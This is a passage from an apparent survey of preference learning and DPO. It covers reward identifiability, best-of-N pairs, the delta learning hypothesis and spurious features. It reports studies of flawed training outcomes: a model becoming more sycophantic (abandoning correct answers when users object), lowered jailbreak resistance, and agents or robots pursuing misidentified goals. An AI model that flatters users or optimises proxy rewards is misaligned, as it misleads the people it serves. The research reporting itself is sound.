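In practice, a reward model can't score every response independently, and this can produce worse errors. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Suppose everyone ranks a 100-word answer first, a 120-word answer second and a 10-word answer last, and the reward must be linear in length. In two of the three comparisons, the preferred answer is much longer, so the fitted reward increases with length and ranks the 120-word answer first, although everyone prefers the 100-word answer. No reward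 of this form gets all three comparisons right.

A learner can also recover rewards accurately without predicting preference probabilities accurately. Pukdee and colleagues generated preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, then altered them so that they no longer fit but the best-fitting rewards stayed the same. With 131,072 pairs, the learned rewards were close to the target in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data would shrink the first error towards zero but not the second, because the model cannot fit the altered preferences exactly.

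### Margin and connectivity

Even with a correct model, a finite dataset gives only an estimate of the reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that two quantities limit how often this estimate ranks responses correctly: the margin, which is the difference between two responses' true rewards, and the error in the estimate of that difference. If the error is smaller than the margin, the estimate ranks the two responses correctly.

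Connectivity describes how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in use. Take any two candidate rewards, f and g. Write Δf for the gap that f gives a training pair, and Δg for the gap that g gives it. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g),

where the average in the numerator runs over the training pairs and the variance in the denominator over the responses that a developer will use for testing. The value is low if two rewards nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree on the test responses, because the data then do little to separate them. The upper bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove for the squared error in reward gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity.

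When each response has its own reward and the test weights all responses equally, connectivity depends only on the comparison frequencies. The results for three responses are below.

| Comparisons in the training data | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 3 |
| First with third and second with third, half each | 1.5 |
| First with second 98%, each other pair 1% | 0.09 |
| First with second only | 0 |

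In the third row, the data do connect all the responses, so unlimited data would give the right reward. But the error bound is 33 times as large as in the first row, because so few comparisons show where the third response belongs.

In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues held the target reward fixed and varied the negatives from mostly very poor items to mostly very good ones. They adjusted the chosen items each time to keep the log ratio the same. Both extremes had low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, which makes sense because connectivity describes the worst case.

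They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instruction-following comparisons. Another reward model supplied the test labels.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
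| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety and have much lower connectivity to the test. That supports the theory, but there are only four datasets, and they differ in many other ways. PKU-SafeRLHF does no worse than HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of its connectivity and slightly smaller margins. UltraFeedback's first place is unsurprising because the test was made from UltraFeedback.

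### Pairs made from the best of N responses

Developers often make preference pairs by generating N responses to a prompt and having a person or a model pick the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either a random one of the others (best-versus-random) or the worst (best-versus-worst). *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what reward such pairs define, assuming that the judge always correctly identifies the best response and that there are no ties.

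The mathematics is simplest for a variant that developers don't normally use, best-versus-independent, in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same generator. Let p(y) be the probability that the generator produces y, let F(y) be the probability that it produces y or something worse, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it produces something strictly worse. All N candidates are no better than y with probability F(y)^N, and all are strictly worse with probability F⁻(y)^N. Response y is the best of the batch in the first case but not the second, so the probability that it is the chosen response is F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. Since the chosen and rejected responses are independent, the reward is the log ratio

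r(y) = log { [F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N] / p(y) }.

With four equally likely responses and N = 4, the calculation from worst to best is:

| Response | Probability of being chosen | Probability of being rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1/256 | 1/4 | −4.16 |
| Third | 15/256 | 1/4 | −1.45 |
| Second | 65/256 | 1/4 | 0.02 |
| Best | 175/256 | 1/4 | 1.01 |

The order is always correct. Since p(y) = F(y) − F⁻(y), the fraction inside the logarithm is the average slope of the curve t^N between F⁻(y) and F(y). The curve gets steeper as t rises, and better responses occupy intervals at higher t, so they have higher rewards. The order is also correct if the rejected response is the worst of a separate batch, in which case the rewards in the example are −5.16, −1.47, 1.47 and 5.16.

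The distances between rewards don't show how much better one response is than another. The formula contains only each response's rank and the generator's probabilities, so the best response gets 1.01 whether it is slightly or vastly better than the second. The distances also depend on how often the generator produces each response. If it produces the best and worst responses 45 percent of the time each and the middle two 5 percent each, the gap between best and worst shrinks from 5.2 to 3.1. The quality of those two responses hasn't changed, but the generator now produces the responses between them less often.

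In the two methods that developers do use, both responses come from the same batch, so the chosen response is always better than the rejected one. The conditional preference distribution therefore assigns probability 1 to the better response in every pair. The Bradley–Terry model can reach a probability of 1 only with an infinite reward gap, so there is no exact solution, and widening the gaps always reduces the loss. How large the gaps become depends on the limits set by the model or the training procedure.

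The independent variant avoids this because the fresh draw is sometimes better than the best of the batch. In the example with four responses, this happens in about one pair in eight, after discarding pairs of identical responses. These apparently wrong pairs keep the reward gaps finite. A judge who sometimes makes mistakes would have a similar effect on pairs from a single batch.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the practical methods approach their independent counterparts as N grows, if the rewards available to the learner are bounded and form a convex set. For best-versus-random, the average squared difference in reward gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1. For best-versus-worst, it shrinks exponentially with N. The constant depends on the bound on rewards, so the guarantee is weak for a small batch and a large neural network. When N = 2, the two practical methods are identical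 because the batch has only one other response to reject.

A larger N widens the margins roughly in proportion to N, but it lowers connectivity because the best response appears in more of the pairs and comparisons between middling responses become rare. In simulations of best-versus-independent data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8, although larger values did better when pairs were scarce. With real prompts, larger values also helped on small datasets, but their advantage faded as the data grew and never reversed. The best N therefore depends partly on how many pairs a developer can collect.

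### Whether human judgements follow a log ratio

A log ratio can describe preference pairs that a procedure built from two sources, but people's judgements may have little to do with a response's source. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested one such ratio, which compares how likely people are to write a response with how likely a reference model is to produce it. They were interested in this ratio because training that maximises reward while penalising departures from the reference model reproduces human writing only if the reward is proportional to the ratio's logarithm, up to a constant for each prompt.

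To estimate the ratio, they trained three versions of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written answers, each from a different source. A response's score is its log probability under the new version minus its log probability under the original. When a human answer was paired with one from the original model, all three versions scored the human answer higher in nearly every case.

They then applied the scores to 5,000 human comparisons from each of three datasets, HH-RLHF, WebGPT and SHP. The scores agreed only weakly with people's preferences, which gave little sign that people prefer answers that people are more likely to write. Longer answers tended to win in all three datasets, so the researchers repeated the test on pairs of similar length, and agreement fell to chance or reversed. These estimates are less precise because only 370 to 810 pairs per dataset were close enough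 in length.

This doesn't contradict the log-ratio theorem, which concerns the frequencies of chosen and rejected responses. Yuan and colleagues compared human writing with a model's output, whereas in each of the three datasets, the chosen and rejected responses came from the same kind of source. People wrote both in SHP, and models wrote both in the other two.

The finding matters for a developer who makes pairs by labelling a human answer as chosen and a model's answer as rejected. If the two answers are independent given the prompt, the theorem applies, and the reward is the log ratio of human to model probability, which is the quantity the three versions estimated. This ratio distinguishes human writing almost perfectly but hardly predicts which of two answers people prefer. A reward model trained on such pairs could therefore score very well on held-out pairs of the same kind by learning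 to recognise human authorship, without learning what makes an answer good.

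## How rejected responses steer language model training

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use a separate reward model, so the rejected responses directly affect what the language model writes. Since 2025, several groups have tested the size of this effect by changing the rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones the same.

### The reward inside DPO

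DPO begins with two copies of a language model. Training changes one copy, while the other, the reference model, stays as it was. The implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x compares the two:

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the trained copy's probability of writing the response and π_ref is the reference model's. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The developer sets β, often to 0.1. Papers also use β for the rationality parameter, a different quantity that is written b here.

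DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry model. For a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)).

At the start the two copies are identical, so every reward is zero and each response in a pair has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. At β = 0.1, reaching 90 percent confidence requires the chosen response's probability to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, relative to the rejected one's. Small changes to each token, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, can produce this factor because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the rejected response's probability stays the same, making each token in a 200-token chosen response 12 percent more likely is enough.

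Each DPO training step pushes the log probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with equal weight. This weight shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log probabilities, so it can decrease even while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log probability drops faster. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that rejected responses dominate the loss, and that DPO therefore often fails to make the chosen responses more likely. They propose a variant that limits the influence of the rejected responses.

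### The policy that minimises the loss

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out where this training would end. They assume that chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The policy that minimises the loss is then

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]^(1/β).

The logarithm of the ratio in brackets was the reward for pairs from two separate sources. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so if a response is 1.2 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its reference probability is multiplied by 1.2¹⁰, about 6.2, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. For a ratio of 2, the factor is 1,024.

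In the earlier example, three responses make up 50, 40 and 10 percent of the chosen ones. Suppose the reference model writes each a third of the time.

| β | Shares among the rejected responses | First response at the optimum | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third each | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 0.1 | One third each | 90.3% | 9.7% | Almost never |
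| 0.1 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.02% | 99.98% | Almost never |

In the first row, the rejected responses match the reference model's output and β is 1, so the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Lowering β to 0.1 with the same data makes the model produce the first response almost every time. Then changing only the rejected responses makes it produce the second response almost every time.

The formula for the optimum assumes unlimited data and a model that can set the probability of every response separately. Developers typically stop training after one or two passes through the data, well before the model reaches that optimum. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of training than to its result.

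*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning in reverse. Suppose the chosen responses are just the reference model's ordinary output. To reach a target distribution π*, the negatives should then follow

p₋(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_ref(y) / π*(y)]^β.

Substituting this into Pan and colleagues' formula gives π*. At β = 0.1, to double one response's probability relative to another's, the first needs to appear in the negatives only about 7 percent less often, relative to the second, than it does in the reference model's output. Only the negatives steer the model here, but a developer has to know the target distribution to construct them.

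### Three bold sections against two

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how a response's effect in training depends on the response it is paired with. They used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, prompts that ended with a request for bolded sections. The same model wrote the training responses, each with an exact number of sections that was checked automatically. They collected 16,384 training examples.

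Some copies of the model then learned by imitating a set of responses, which simply made those responses more likely. Others learned from pairs of responses through DPO. Before this training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 sections on new prompts.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
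| Imitation | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training on a three-section response alone lowered the model's section count to 4.4, while training on it as the preferred response over a two-section one raised the count to 81.1. Reversing the pairs, so that the three-section response was rejected, lowered the count to 1.1. The count hardly changed when both responses had three sections, as one would expect of a feature they share.

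A linear reward explains why the model moved toward more sections. If the reward rises or falls steadily with the number of sections, a preference for three over two can only make the slope positive, so every added section increases the reward. The model trained on these pairs ended up putting nearly every word in bold, and in one example it went from 5 sections to 89.

Someone who prefers three sections to two might want as many as possible, or might think three is about right. The training pairs fit both goals equally well, and the model learned something close to the first. Pairs in which three sections were preferred to ten would have distinguished the two goals. Imitating nine-section responses also made the model overshoot, to 24.6 sections, so the problem isn't specific to training on pairs. Only DPO raised the count using responses that had fewer sections than the model already wrote.

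### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model may improve by learning to prefer a weak response to a weaker one, even if it could already write something better than either.

Researchers first took an existing collection of preference pairs and removed every response from a model that was about as good as, or better than, the Llama models they were training. In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter (8B) Llama model learned to prefer its own responses to those of its 3B sibling on 50,000 prompts, so no chosen response came from a model stronger than the one being trained. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

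| Trained model and pairs | Before training | Imitating the chosen responses | DPO | DPO with the pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, weak over weaker | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Llama 8B, weak over weaker | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Llama 8B, its own over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

The gains are small, and 0.4 points could easily be partly due to chance. The difference from imitation is much larger, at 5 points for the 3B model and 8.4 for the 8B model on the filtered pairs.

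The comparison with Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models, is more impressive. Tülu 3's preference data came from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the prompts, but replaced the responses with those of two small models from one family and always marked the larger model's response as chosen.

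| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

These are averages over eleven benchmarks. Geng and colleagues picked the best of five random seeds for their best setup, and the Tülu 3 developers also selected their best run, so the 0.4-point lead means little. More importantly, training on much weaker chosen responses worked about as well. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5 percent of the time, and training on them gave a score of 62.9.

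A proof for a simple classifier suggests why this can work. It represents the student and its two teachers as directions in a space with many dimensions, where a smaller angle to the true direction means higher accuracy. Training on the pairs moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. This difference points partly towards the true direction because the stronger teacher is closer to it. The difference also contains both teachers' mistakes, but with many dimensions, randomly oriented mistakes seldom line up with the student's own. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, at least nine in ten teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

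Real models make systematic mistakes, and two models can differ in more than quality. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The open model Olmo 3 did so 12 percent of the time before DPO. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's raised this to 35 percent, and reversing the same pairs lowered it to 0.6 percent. The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, yet Blank and colleagues found no blatant example of giving in in the DPO data. Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the trained models.

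Such differences don't always carry over to the trained model. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, training Tülu to prefer the 3B Qwen model's responses to the 1.5B model's cut its average score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one. But the 3B Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the 1B one, and training Tülu to prefer its responses still lowered the score to 82.0. Tülu 3's own preference pairs lowered it to 79.1, so Geng and colleagues suspect the shared prompts partly caused the drop.

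Attempts to use delta learning elsewhere have had mixed results. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a first attempt to improve an older set of pairs, by using better models to write the responses, gained nothing. The paper suggests that the two responses in each pair had become too good to differ much. Pairs with more contrast did better, and the final data combined delta learning pairs with pairs that a GPT model had judged.

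Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that training on pairs from only two models worked much worse than training on pairs from many. A 1B Olmo model gained an average of 4.80 points from its original judge-ranked pairs and lost 0.14 from two-model pairs. The researchers attribute the gap to spurious features, in this case habits of style that reveal which model wrote a response. The trained model's size doesn't explain the disagreement with Geng and colleagues, because Curci and colleagues saw a similar shortfall in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement may arise because Geng and colleagues tuned the amount of data and the random seed as well as the usual settings.

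### How good the chosen and rejected responses are

Pan and colleagues also began with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but they concluded that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They collected five responses to each prompt and had a reward model rank them. In one series of experiments, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In the other, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one.

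The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the trained model's answers with a fixed set of answers. A correction removes the advantage of longer answers. Each score is the average of three runs with β set to 0.1. The untrained model scored 12.7.

| Chosen | Rejected | Trained on UltraFeedback prompts | Trained on Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
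| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response made a difference of at most 2.9. Improving only the chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues tested these effects separately. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses added 8.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8.

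The pattern is clearest on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all seven UltraFeedback mixtures scored between 78.6 and 80.8, with no clear trend in either series.

This asymmetry doesn't follow from the formula for the optimum, where doubling a response's share of the chosen responses has the same effect as halving its share of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues' explanation is that two sets of rejected responses can differ a great deal in how often they include responses that are rare among the chosen ones. The ratio of chosen share to rejected share is low for those responses in both sets, so the trained model avoids them either way. In the three-response example, by contrast, the rejected responses overlap with the chosen ones, and changing their shares changes which response wins.

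### Whether the two findings conflict

Pan and colleagues varied how bad the rejected response was but always kept the better response as the chosen one. In terms of bold sections, they compared a preference for three over two with a preference for three over one. Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs compare three over two with two over three. Both results can be right, because reversing a pair reverses what it teaches, while making the rejected response even worse may add little.

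Geng and colleagues' own data support this. They built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Even Pan and colleagues' smallest gaps may have been above that level, though the two groups measured quality on different scales.

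The two studies do disagree about how much better chosen responses help. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, improving the chosen responses stopped helping much once they came from a model about as good as the one in training. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, AlpacaEval scores kept rising up to the best responses available. Geng and colleagues measured an average over eleven benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues relied mainly on a judge's preference between answers. Pan and colleagues also picked the best of five responses to each prompt, while Geng and colleagues took every chosen response from a single model, good or bad.

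Taking the chosen responses from a strong model doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B Qwen model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model. The training made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own.

### Whether a model can surpass its chosen examples

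Pan and colleagues write that it is unreasonable to expect a model to produce much better responses than the chosen ones. They point to the case where β is 1 and the negatives come from the reference model, where the optimum is to copy the chosen responses. But the same formula gives a different optimum at β = 0.1. In the earlier table, the trained model writes the first response 90 percent of the time, although that response makes up only half of the chosen ones. If the first response is also the best, the model's responses are better on average than the chosen ones.

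The formula still doesn't account for 81 bold sections, because no chosen or rejected response has that many. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, but their proof assumes that training can adjust each response's score independently. A neural network shares its parameters across all responses, so training it on a comparison between three sections and two also changes the probability that it writes 81.

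The bold-section result therefore shows that the chosen responses don't cap a countable feature, but it doesn't show that quality can rise the same way, since a text with nearly every word in bold is worse than one with three headings. The Tülu comparison is better evidence about quality. The 3B Qwen model scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and Tülu-3-8B-SFT went from 12.2 to 36.1 after learning to prefer that model's responses to a weaker model's. Tülu's GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 81.5 when the chosen responses came from a Llama model that scores 75.7. So the chosen responses don't set a strict limit, at least for a student that may already have abilities it wasn't using. They still matter, since the weakest source of chosen responses also gave the smallest gain.

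### Negatives from the model being trained

A rejected response chosen before training may be something the model would never write. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that a fixed set of comparisons can miss failures that appear only in the model's own output. One remedy is to sample rejected responses from the model as it trains, which researchers call on-policy sampling.

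Pan and colleagues prove that if the chosen responses stay fixed and every rejected response is a fresh sample from the current model, DPO with a small β is nearly the same as imitating the chosen responses with an added pull towards the reference model. This is because imitation already involves a comparison. A model's probabilities sum to 1, so making one response more likely takes probability away from the others. Lowering the probability of random samples from the model adds nothing on average, because the effects cancel out.

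If the three-section responses were instead paired with rejected responses from the untrained Llama model, which writes about six sections, the theorem predicts that the model would learn to write fewer sections, as it did after imitation. When the rejected responses had two sections, the model wrote 81.1 sections after training.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction with the best UltraFeedback responses as the chosen ones.

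| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Imitation | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, the model's own negatives | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, fixed negatives (high) | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, fixed negatives (worst) | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Using the model's own responses as negatives gave results close to those of imitation, as the theorem predicts. They did slightly better than the worst fixed negatives on AlpacaEval but worse on the other four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics.

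Other studies replace the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed pairs with pairs in which the model had written both responses. The same preference model labelled both kinds. These are the AlpacaEval 2 scores after one round of training.

| Model | Before | After fixed pairs | After pairs of its own responses |
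|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Zephyr at first did better with fixed pairs than with pairs of its own responses. In a second round, after training on fixed pairs, it gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more fixed pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses early in training and high-quality ones later. That fits the table, since both responses in a pair may be poor when a weak model wrote them. But the preferred and rejected responses both changed, so the results don't isolate the effect of the rejected ones.

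The same problem affects Pan and colleagues' experiment with mixed data. They replaced one response in 10 percent of the pairs with the best of eight that the model had written, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the model's response scored higher than the original chosen response, it became the chosen one and the original became the rejected one. Some of the gain may therefore come from higher-quality chosen responses.

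A developer can also keep the fixed pairs and add the model's own output. Sun (2026) does this in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* by penalising the reference model's most likely response. The penalty applies only while the model in training still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The method improved AlpacaEval win rates by about 5 percent (relative) for two models.

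Using a model's own responses as negatives can weaken safety training when the chosen responses come from a stronger model. *More is Less* (2025) reports that such pairs led to much poorer safety than pairs in which the model had written both responses, although data from several models helped on general tasks. Superficial cues were enough to tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so the model could reduce its loss by learning to sound like the stronger model instead of learning what to refuse.

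In mathematics, the kind of mistake in a negative seems to matter. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses a different training method from DPO, kept the same positive examples on 16,254 prompts and changed only the negatives. Near-correct negatives raised average accuracy by 2.02 points and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 3.92 points. Clearly invalid negatives lowered these measures by 0.52 and 4.03 points. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, by contrast, training with the worst negatives gave the best AlpacaEval results. The mathematics comparison used a single training seed, but its result is plausible. A near-correct solution shares most of its steps with a correct one, so the two differ mainly in the mistake, whereas an invalid answer differs from a correct one in almost everything.

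## How comparisons that mix features teach a wrong goal

The two responses in most preference pairs differ in several ways at once, unlike a correct solution and a near-correct one. The better answer may also be longer, neater and more confident, and the data show only that it was preferred.

### Features that never differ, and features that always differ together

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a feature that never differs within a pair cancels out, so the data don't determine its weight. Features that always differ together cause another problem. If the correct answer in every pair is also exactly one unit longer than the other, the data determine only the sum of the weights on correctness and length. Weights of 2 on correctness and 0 on length predict the same choices as 0 and 2, or even −1 and 3.

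The weights then depend on something other than the data, which can be as arbitrary as the unit used to measure length. Suppose the chosen answer is always better by 1 on correctness and by 3 on length, and training starts with both weights at zero. Each step changes the weights in proportion to these differences, so length ends up with three times the weight of correctness. The difference in length is also three times as large, so length accounts for nine tenths of the gap in reward between the two answers. If a correct answer is then compared with a wrong one that is 3 units longer, the wrong one gets the higher reward. If the developer had measured length in units ten times as large, the difference in length would have been 0.3, and correctness would have accounted for more than nine tenths of the gap.

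*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the end always meant getting the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had received the true reward throughout training, so a policy can learn the wrong goal from features that always occur together, even when nobody has to infer the reward.

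### When the correct answer is usually longer

Features in real data are seldom perfectly correlated. Suppose judges care only about correctness, each pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer is longer in 90 percent of pairs. A reward that depends only on length then matches the judges' choices 90 percent of the time, including on new pairs of the same kind. On pairs where length is independent of correctness, the reward's accuracy drops to 50 percent. A language model trained to maximise this reward will write longer answers, but nothing in the reward makes them more correct. If half of the model's answers are right whatever their length, picking the longest of 16 still gives a right answer half the time.

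If a learner could see which answer was correct, correctness would explain every choice and length only nine in ten. But a reward model usually has only an imperfect cue to correctness. Suppose the cue points to the correct answer 80 percent of the time, independently of length. The best way to combine the cue with length is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln 4 = 1.39 for the cue and ln 9 = 2.20 for length. Because length has the larger weight, the combined prediction follows length whenever the two disagree.

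| What the reward depends on | Accuracy on pairs like the training data | Accuracy when length is independent of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 90% | 50% |
| The cue to correctness | 80% | 80% |
| The best combination of both | 90% | 50% |
| Correctness itself | 100% | 100% |

The combination relies on length because length predicts these pairs best, so more pairs of the same kind will only reinforce that reliance. A cue that was right 95 percent of the time would have a weight of 2.94, and the reward would follow it instead of length.

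Surface features help predict real preferences. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that ten standard reward models all scored below 0.74 on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores rose to as much as 0.84 when the models also received each response's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. Toxicity is a good reason to reject a response, so not all of this gain is spurious.

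Pairs from two fixed models can tie features to the label very tightly. Curci and colleagues give a formula for a feature that a response either has or lacks. If it appears in a share p₊ of chosen responses and p₋ of rejected ones, independently, then this feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½·|p₊ − p₋|.

If a feature appears in 90 percent of the chosen model's responses and 10 percent of the rejected model's, a learner that looks only at that feature and guesses on ties will pick the chosen response 90 percent of the time. The gap comes from how the two models differ, so it doesn't average out as the dataset grows. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82 percent of pairs, compared with 55 percent in the original dataset, which used many models and a judge.

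Matching lengths wouldn't have been enough. Curci and colleagues gave a classifier only formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, from answers to maths problems. On the same scale from guessing to perfect, it scored 0.83 and 1.00 for two pairs of models, and in one of those pairs the models' answers barely differed in length. A feature can also be more common in the chosen model's answers for maths but in the rejected model's for coding. These differences cancel out in an overall count, but a reward model can still use each of them.

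### High accuracy and bad behaviour in simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), an early controlled study, tested what happens when a learner optimises a reward inferred from such pairs. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers used the true reward to label the pairs, so the labels contained no mistakes. To get behaviour of varying quality, they replaced some of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones, much as D-REX does. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and a new policy on that reward model.

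| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs (52,326 training pairs) | Success with 780 pairs | Success with 7,140 pairs | Success with 52,326 pairs | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model trained on the most data scored the failing new policy higher than the successful one, so the new policies weren't failing for lack of training.

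In the feeding task, nearly every trajectory approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back almost always moved it closer to the mouth. The learned reward therefore kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, good trajectories had slightly faster joint movements, so the learned reward put a small weight on speed. The policy could make the arm spin much faster than in any training example, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. An error too small to matter on new pairs can thus dominate the reward once a policy pushes the feature far outside its usual range.

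Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on. When the reward model had no information about the food, success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

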